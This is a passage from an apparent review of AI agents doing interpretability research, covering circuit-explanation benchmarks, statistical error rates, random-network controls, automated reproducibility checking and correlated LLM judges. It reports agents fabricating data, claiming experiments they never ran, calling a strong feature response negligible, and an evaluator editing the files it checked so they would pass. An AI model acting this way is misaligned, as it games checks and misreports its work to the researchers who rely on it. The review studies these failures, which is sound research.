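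The experts' lead is some evidence that their explanations captured something real, because this test does not assume the experts were right. The coloured-objects circuit is an exception, as their groups for it scored barely above zero. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones.

A system could get a good swap score by grouping the right heads and still misdescribe what they do. Two heads that do the same job in different layers could also fail when swapped, because each has adapted to the information available at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

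### Circuits with a known program

Khan and colleagues avoided memorised answers and doubtful labels by starting from *InterpBench*, the collection of 86 small networks trained to follow known programs. They left out the two IOI networks, because a language model might remember that circuit, and used the programs to write a correct description of every component in the other 84. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 163 components, typically one or two per circuit, and most of them are MLP layers.

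One network calculates what share of the letters so far are x's. For "c, x, a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The researchers' agent, HyVE, explained the MLP layer as follows:

1. **Observe.** It wrote and ran code to compare the layer's output on different letters. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the other letters' outputs differed from one another by no more than 0.07.
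2. **Hypothesise.** It proposed that the layer detects whether a letter is "x".
3. **Validate.** It replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for another letter. This moved the network's answer about 97% of the way to what it would be without the x. The reverse swap had a similar effect.

If the test had refuted the hypothesis, HyVE would have proposed another, up to a limit of three. After studying every component, HyVE assigns each a broad role from a set of five, such as detecting a property or combining two signals. It also describes each component in words and states the whole circuit's task.

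The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the written answers, and the researchers kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with human ratings. In the table, a description earns 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The last two columns show how task accuracy changed when the researchers removed a stage.

| Model | Correct role | Description score | Correct task | Correct task, no observation | Correct task, no validation |
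|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 23% | 24% |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are stricter, and even the best model got only a little over half the credit.

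Both stages helped every model identify the task, though sometimes by only a point or two. Testing improved the descriptions surprisingly little, since the average description score fell by at most 0.07 without it. Most of that score therefore came from the agent's first hypothesis, which fits Haklay and colleagues' finding that a single pass over fixed results did about as well as an agent. But nobody can tell which of the first hypotheses are right without an experiment. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct description should not count as a mechanistic explanation until someone has tested it.

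### Proposing and testing

The researchers rated the agents' work on 17 components to find where it went wrong. They scored each hypothesis and each test plan from 0 to 2. A hypothesis was scored on how well it fitted the agent's own observations, and a test plan on whether its result could support or refute the hypothesis. The last column shows how often the agents' code ran without an error on the full benchmark.

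| Model | Hypothesis fits observations | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

For 16 of the 17 components, the three proprietary models proposed hypotheses that fully fitted their observations. Their tests were weaker, and no model was good at both planning tests and coding them. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed, while Claude usually wrote working code for plans that often tested only part of the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable testing is the main obstacle.

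The result is less clear for proposing hypotheses, because a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong. One agent correctly described the attention head in the x-counting network as calculating a running share, but wrongly added that it attends mostly to x's. The head attends equally to all the letters so far and averages the marks. One plan for testing this head replaced its output with an average and checked whether the running share became less accurate. That would happen under either description, so the experiment could not have exposed the mistake. A better test would change how the head divides its attention, but the agent would have to think of equal attention as an alternative before it could design one.

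The ratings also come from a small sample. Only one of the researchers rated the hypotheses. Two people rated the plans and often disagreed, although they agreed very closely on the final descriptions. The evidence therefore suggests that these agents write weak tests, but the exact scores are not very reliable.

Coding errors are probably easier to fix than weak plans. Many came from mixing up the dimensions of a table of numbers or misusing a software library, and Khan and colleagues suggest that simpler tools would prevent some of them. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

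An agent may also skip the test. The researchers gave 31 of the circuits to the coding agent Claude Code, using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but without imposing HyVE's three stages. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

Yet Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did on these circuits, about 77% of the time. Both had seen examples of the network's inputs and outputs, so naming the task did not require understanding the circuit. HyVE did better on the roles and descriptions of individual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that an agent that studies only behaviour can still be useful if its explanations predict the model's behaviour on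 new inputs. But such an agent has not explained the model's internal mechanism.

### An arithmetic circuit in Llama

The benchmark networks are tiny, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. A team that included one of Khan's co-authors had already found the circuit and published it after the agents' reported training cut-offs. Khan's team selected ten of the circuit's components and ran its own experiments to work out what each one does. Five attention heads carry the three numbers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. One MLP layer helps with the calculation. The other four components seem to promote the right answer, but removing any one of them has little or no effect.

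Three people rated the descriptions.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often mistook a signal associated with the answer for a cause of it. This mistake is easy to make with the final MLP layer. According to the logit lens, the right answer was among the layer's top five predictions on 57% of prompts, more than for any other MLP layer. But when the researchers replaced the layer's output with zeros, the model's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%. Doing the same to the head that carries the first number reduced accuracy to 19%.

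Claude found a backup head that it would have missed if it had stopped after its first test. The head attended mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed that it was the main carrier of that number. Removing the head made no difference, which refuted the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two other heads that carry the same number, and accuracy fell substantially. Wang and colleagues had discovered the Backup Name Movers in a similar way.

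On the benchmark, Gemini had written the best descriptions by a narrow margin and identified the most tasks. One circuit with ten components is too small a sample to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to a real one.

### When the agent also has to search

HyVE and Haklay and colleagues' agent both start with a circuit that someone has already found, so neither study tests whether an agent could choose a behaviour, find the components behind it and explain them without help. Neither study compared its agent with researchers who had to explain the same components with the same tools and a time limit. The published explanations are the closest thing to a human baseline, but the researchers who wrote them had the harder job of finding the circuits as well.

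In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or descriptions of medical symptoms, and asked them to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represented it among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote passages with and without the concept and measured which features responded. Over 20 tasks, the researchers compared the features chosen by ten agents with those chosen by experts. Most of the agents ran on newer models than HyVE had used.

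| Measure | Best agent score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the concept and not to similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Makes the model write about or in the concept when amplified | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right text, but were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. Tan and colleagues see this as a gap in the agents' ability to establish causes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agents could measure a feature's activity but had no tool for amplifying it, so they could not test its effect before choosing it. Some of the expert features also came from a public list of features that people already used to steer the model.

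The transcripts are more informative about the agents' reasoning. Many of the test passages were well designed. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, it found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", saw that the feature responded to those too, concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

But the agents sometimes drew poor conclusions from good experiments. While looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then chose a feature that was more active on the English passage (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Another model, GLM-5.2, looked for a feature that responds to medical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, and the feature responded strongly, with an activity of 70.25.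 GLM-5.2 submitted the feature anyway and called the response negligible in its report.

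## How automation changes the errors

People also make the mistake GLM-5.2 made when it called a strong response negligible. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda warned that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research". Automation changes which mistakes are common and who can catch them, but it doesn't remove this problem.

| Way of working | Typical error | Who can catch it |
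|---|---|---|
| Manual analysis | Looking mostly at examples that fit the explanation | Someone with different data or a rival explanation |
| Search pipeline | A high score for reasons unrelated to the mechanism | Someone who changes the metric or runs the search on a random network |
| Interpretability agent | A convincing report of something the experiments did not test | Someone who reads the code and reruns it |

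The belief that the BERT neuron detected questions about songs is a typical manual error, since a researcher who read only Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a similar habit among sparse autoencoder researchers, who pick out features that "look interpretable".

A search algorithm is not biased toward a particular explanation, but it will keep anything that raises its score. A search that scores circuits by logit difference therefore drops the Negative Name Movers, which lower that score, and the resulting circuit looks just like a correct one.

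Labelling scores can mislead in the same way. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested whether simple rules could answer the test questions of four public labelling pipelines without reading the label. On one set of marked passages, a rule that used only the centre token scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The language model that produced the published scores probably didn't rely on this clue, because its scores hardly changed without it, and the study doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong. But a high score on such questions is weak evidence that the label is good. The paper recommends reporting each labelling score alongside the best score a rule can get without the label.

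Agents' reports can hide their mistakes. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability research and finds them biased towards optimism. Some invented data when a bug blocked the real experiment. Others described a mediocre score as "meaningful signal", or treated 100% accuracy caused by a bug as a breakthrough. Chenhao Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an agent that "validated" a circuit just by checking that each component was on the list the agent had started from. Another agent claimed to have run knockout experiments that were not in its code. Goodfire used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may make these mistakes less often.

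### How many accepted findings are wrong

Even a properly run test accepts some false explanations, and a pipeline runs many tests. Suppose a pipeline tests 100,000 explanations, a tenth of them true, and the test accepts 80% of the true explanations and 5% of the false ones. Suppose also that a researcher uses the same test on 20 well-chosen explanations, half of them true. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

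| | True explanations accepted | False explanations accepted | Share of accepted findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 10,000 × 0.8 = 8,000 | 90,000 × 0.05 = 4,500 | 4,500 / 12,500 = 36% |
| Researcher | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 8.5 = 6% |
| Pipeline with 0.5% false positives | 10,000 × 0.8 = 8,000 | 90,000 × 0.005 = 450 | 450 / 8,450 = 5% |

The pipeline's error rate is higher because a smaller share of the explanations it tests are true. If the researcher tested 20 explanations chosen at random from the pipeline's list, 36% of the accepted ones would be wrong on average, the same as for the pipeline. The pipeline also finds a thousand times as many true explanations.

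Researchers can easily lose their advantage by trying several analyses of each explanation and reporting any that works. With five unrelated analyses, a false explanation has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of passing at least once, and about 18% of the accepted findings are wrong.

The last row of the table assumes that a stricter test still accepts 80% of the true explanations. It usually accepts fewer unless researchers collect more data. If it accepted only 40%, the pipeline would accept 4,000 true explanations and 450 false ones, so about 10% of the accepted explanations would be wrong, and it would miss 6,000 true ones. Researchers can collect more data fairly easily, because they can run a network on as many prompts as they like.

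*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians develop methods for screening thousands of neurons at once. Enkhbayar has tried one on sparse autoencoder features. It gives each feature a decoy that is related to the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to the right answer. A classifier receives both, and each feature gets a score:

W = size of the weight on the real feature − size of the weight on its decoy

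If a feature is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of Pythia-70M for relevance to whether film reviews were favorable or unfavorable, and kept 129, aiming for no more than 10% false discoveries on average.

Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. Some may have missed the threshold for lack of data, or may matter for something other than sentiment. The guarantee also relies on treating the features as if they followed a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often zero.

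### Convincing explanations of random networks

A stricter threshold protects against chance findings, but not against a method that would find something in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is mainly about this second problem.

The salmon result was a chance error. The neuroscientists tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this mistake with a version of BERT whose weights are random. Across 300 film-review sentences, some patterns in the network's activity had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive. The usual correction for multiple tests would remove these results.

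In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to read the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer of the trained BERT. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies. Many people would take the better-than-chance results as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, but random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and the words often reveal the sentiment.

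Some results pass the control. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on random ones. In Pythia-160M, probes could partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from the numbers that represent its name, even before the first layer. Random layers made the prediction slightly worse, while the trained layers kept more of the information, and the gap was clear by the last layer. Comparing the two helps distinguish what the network learned from what was already in its input.

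To turn this into a test, researchers run the same method on B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match, since 1/21 is about 0.048. But a pipeline needs at least 199 to keep its false positive rate to 0.5%. This could take a lot of computation for a large model, although the paper also suggests controls that take less, such as randomly rotating the activity at one layer.

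The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Before the analysis, researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. For the IOI circuit, the questions might be how the logit difference changes when various heads receive activity from another prompt. The candidate explanations might be all sets of heads, and the error might be the gap between the predicted and actual logit difference.

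Researchers would then report how much the best candidate still gets wrong, how much the answer varies with new prompts or settings, and which alternatives they have ruled out. They would report both circuits if two do equally well.

Researchers could still choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, but readers would see that choice. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar and exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A pipeline's raw output could reasonably count as exploratory, as long as nobody presents it as findings.

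### Rerunning the research

A random network won't show that an agent never ran the experiment it describes, so someone has to check the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that does this using a checklist of yes-or-no questions about a project's plan, code, data and report.

The coherence test checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the recorded results support the conclusions. It also checks for justified choices, error bars or significance tests, and effects large enough to matter.

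To test reproducibility, a model runs the code and checks that each part computes what it should. The same model then repeats the experiment in a new session without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results, which should agree to within 5%.

To test generalisation, it uses the finding to predict what will happen in a different model or on new data, then checks the prediction. It gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case, and one success is enough. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this test is lenient.

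One evaluation covered 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

These rates are high partly because the researchers ran each evaluation three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, even for a minor problem such as redundant code. Human projects passed 79% of the checks overall, and agents' projects passed about 75%. The largest gap was in statistics, where six of the ten human projects and none of the agents' projects passed the check for error bars or significance tests.

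In one replication of the IOI study, an agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported its circuit. But the circuit's score was −4.2% of the model's, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was relying on its memory of published work. In another project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent repeated the analysis and got 0.72. The agent had used only 20 examples without saying so. One of the human projects lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper.

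Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalisation, which take people the longest to check. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

Some of the 51 may not be real mistakes. People and the agent often disagreed about what counted as redundant code, for example, and the agent had three runs while each project had only one human reviewer. The reviewers, who were three of the paper's authors, still rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

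The experts also found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one case, an agent had reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over several tasks, when it came from a single translation task.

When the evaluator could read the project or its report but not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from more than 80% to about 45%, and it reported too many failures. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, until the researchers restricted its access. Tan, who worked on the project, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

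### When one model proposes, tests and judges

MechEvalAgent repeats an agent's experiment with the same model, which may make the same mistake twice. Such correlated errors can affect every stage of an automated pipeline.

If a language model identifies what a text is about but misses which language it is in, as happened with the feature for informal French, it might also mislabel the features for Spanish and Portuguese. If the same model then scores the labels by comparing them with the passages, it will probably miss the language again. Researchers have shared blind spots too, and many accepted the usual account of induction heads before causal scrubbing cast doubt on it. But a pipeline can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

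Measurements offer some protection, because a feature's response to new passages doesn't depend on what any language model has noticed.

Interpretability studies often use one model for several jobs. *DECODE* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B both to write some of its labels and to score all of them. It acknowledges the risk of bias but argues that scoring by classification reduces it, because the scorer doesn't rate the label's quality. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same model to paraphrase labels and to score the paraphrases. They warn that this may have made the scores seem less sensitive to wording than they are.

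When judges do give opinions, they tend to favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias very slightly.

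Judges also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models, and no model judged its own answers. Support for an answer was still 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Familiar wording may explain much of this, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

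A panel of different models helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. So although better models may make fewer mistakes, a panel of them will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

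If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

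Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The table shows what a second judge would do for the pipeline with 100,000 explanations. Suppose that both judges have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, that an explanation must pass both, and that their mistakes are as correlated on true explanations as on false ones. The two middle rows use the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families.

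| Second judge | Correlation | Share of accepted findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Makes identical mistakes | 1 | 36% |
| From the same family | 0.36 | 20% |
| From a different family | 0.26 | 16% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 0 | 3% |

A second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first doesn't help. A judge from a different model family is better than one from the same family, but its mistakes are still far from independent of the first judge's.

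In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the models' judgements, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others, so choosing an accurate judge usually helps more than choosing one from a different family.

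Researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. But if both accept only the false claim, the test can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

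These studies cover medical advice, general knowledge and other everyday tasks for language models. Nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate when models propose and judge explanations of neural networks, so the percentages in the table are a rough guide at best.

### What automation makes easier to check

Automated research can leave a much fuller record than manual research. *MechEvalAgent*, a 2025 blog post, points out that papers by people usually present an idealised version of the work. Agents also record their detours. This helps when correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, which requires a count of them. Researchers rarely write down every hunch they abandon, but an agent's log can include them all. Goodfire has its agents work in notebooks that keep the code, results and comments together, because the agents otherwise left a confusing set of nearly identical files.

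Automation also makes work easy to repeat. Goodfire often gives several agents the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents all run on the same model. Goodfire sometimes has a different company's model review the work instead. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had coded. Rerunning a search on new prompts avoids the problem altogether, because the result comes from the network under study.

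Agents could also do checks that people don't have time for, such as running every analysis on 20 random networks. People would still have to decide which results to trust, and Goodfire says human checking is already the main bottleneck. If each finding took 2.2 hours to check, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to check the 12,500 that the pipeline accepted in the first example.

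Checking a random sample of 100 findings would take about six weeks. If 36 were wrong, the true share would probably be between 26% and 46%, enough to show that the pipeline needs a stricter test. The sample wouldn't show which of the unchecked findings are wrong. Language models could screen those, but they also flag some correct findings as wrong.

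## What is lost when people no longer propose the hypotheses

Stricter checks can remove false explanations from a pipeline's output, but they can't add a true one that no agent proposed. People who stop proposing hypotheses may also stop choosing the questions, inventing the concepts, noticing results that don't fit or understanding the network themselves. A list of accepted findings would not reveal these losses. The evidence on questions and concepts is much better than the evidence on the other two, though most of it comes from AI research in general and from mathematics.

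### Choosing the question

A good test would be to let researchers and agents choose their own questions in the same field, then check some years later whose answers other people had used. Research agents are too new for such a test. Existing studies instead measure whether models agree with experts about which proposals are promising, or whether the models propose what human researchers went on to do.

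*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) took the first approach. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the judgements they felt strongly confident about, agreement with researchers from outside the pair rose to 68%.

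The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would rank 77% of these pairs the same way. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so for 60%. That is barely better than guessing, since flipping a coin for each pair would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Almost all the other models scored within that range.

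They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. There were too few pairs for the differences between models to mean much, but there is little sign that this kind of judgement has improved along with the models' other abilities.

Some of the failures look fairly shallow. According to Baig and colleagues, reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which would mean it got only about four of the other 18 right. Hiding the question improved models' scores by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

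A bigger limitation of the test here is that a model wrote all the proposals. The results show how well models choose between machine-written ideas, but not whether people would have asked better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure favours models that propose what people were about to do anyway, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

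Agents that choose a question and then carry out the research tend to produce competent work of limited interest. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent wrote five papers on questions it had devised. AI reviewers considered them good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. A reviewer at a conference for papers by AI agents similarly said the papers were technically correct, "but they were neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. However, when Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, asked ChatGPT to suggest topics, one of its suggestions became one of the conference's three top papers.

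Models do far better once someone has fixed the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems. Each model or expert designed the experiments and decided what to try next, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.15 or as high as 4.4. Claude's work cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert's.

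The evidence suggests that agents can plan experiments well but are still unreliable at judging which problems are worth studying. Most interpretability agents have not had to choose a problem, because a person gives them a circuit, a feature or a concept to start from.

### Inventing new concepts

A new concept can change what other researchers measure. Superposition led them from studying neurons to training sparse autoencoders, and Nanda and colleagues used the idea that a network adds by moving around a circle to decide which frequencies to remove. One sign of a concept's value is that other people adopt it and find it useful on networks other than the one it came from.

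*A Society of AI Scientists*, the largest study of research agents, found few new concepts of any kind. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the preprint to 19 November and credits it to Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies with code and data. Maier reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) that people chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most of the experiments trained or probed open language models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the work was fairly close to interpretability.

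The researchers measured novelty in two ways that gave very different impressions. First, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers and a matched set of human preprints on ten-point scales, with the authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching their claims to the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

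A gap of 0.39 is small, and the ratings may be unreliable. The Gemini models judged only the text, and the same study found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it checked failed a simple test with scrambled words. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. That process may also have lowered the novelty scores, since a replication isn't supposed to be novel.

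The second comparison covered continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and 76% included a fix that beat the strongest existing method. The figures for the agents' studies were 20% and 11%. Most of the agents' studies did no more than find a problem in a test environment that the agents had built.

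Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than people. That description fits the second comparison much better than the first, but the second is uneven because conferences select papers partly for their novelty, while nobody selected the agents' studies. People also often don't publish negative results, whereas the agents got as much credit for them as for positive ones, and only 22.6% of all their studies supported the main hypothesis. A comparison with all human research, including the failures, would probably show a smaller gap.

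Selection doesn't explain everything, though. When agents and people asked the same question about continual learning, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early high-scoring approach instead of exploring others.

### New ideas where success is easy to check

Other agents have done much better. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model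 for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so they gained nothing by fixing only one version of a problem. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and a method that left either benchmark unchanged would score 0. A separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the benchmark that tested whether a fix worked more widely. The leading method improved the model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

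For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. The human researchers submitted an idea and never learned how well it did, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The result is stronger evidence that agents can use a score to improve their ideas than that their first ideas are better than people's.

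In an experiment that bears more directly on human hypotheses, Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with an idea from one of the researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same survey of research by people, so human ideas were present in every run. The experiment shows only that adding one more human idea made no clear difference.

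The agents tended to copy one another's approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. But when the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged to be novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas from people scored 36 and 41, respectively. In a separate behavioural audit, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Agents may therefore produce conventional work partly because they haven't been asked for novel work.

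*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision, a problem with a clear score.

Agents have also found new results in mathematics. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, describes agents that chose their own research directions within a shared goal, without a central coordinator. They worked on 12 construction problems and two case studies, and their results on five problems went beyond the earlier literature. They also wrote theorems explaining why some of the constructions work.

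These agents did come up with new ideas, although a new construction or training method isn't necessarily a concept that other researchers will adopt. Each success could be tested without relying on anyone's opinion. A computer can check whether a mathematical construction works, and the alignment benchmarks return a number. An agent can try hundreds of strange ideas if the test reliably rejects the bad ones.

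Interpretability has many ways to score explanations, but few would reliably rule out a wrong one. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that perfectly computed the same simple function in one tiny network, and labels for features from random networks score almost as well as labels for features from trained ones. An agent could spend 48 hours raising either kind of score without getting closer to the right explanation. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark.

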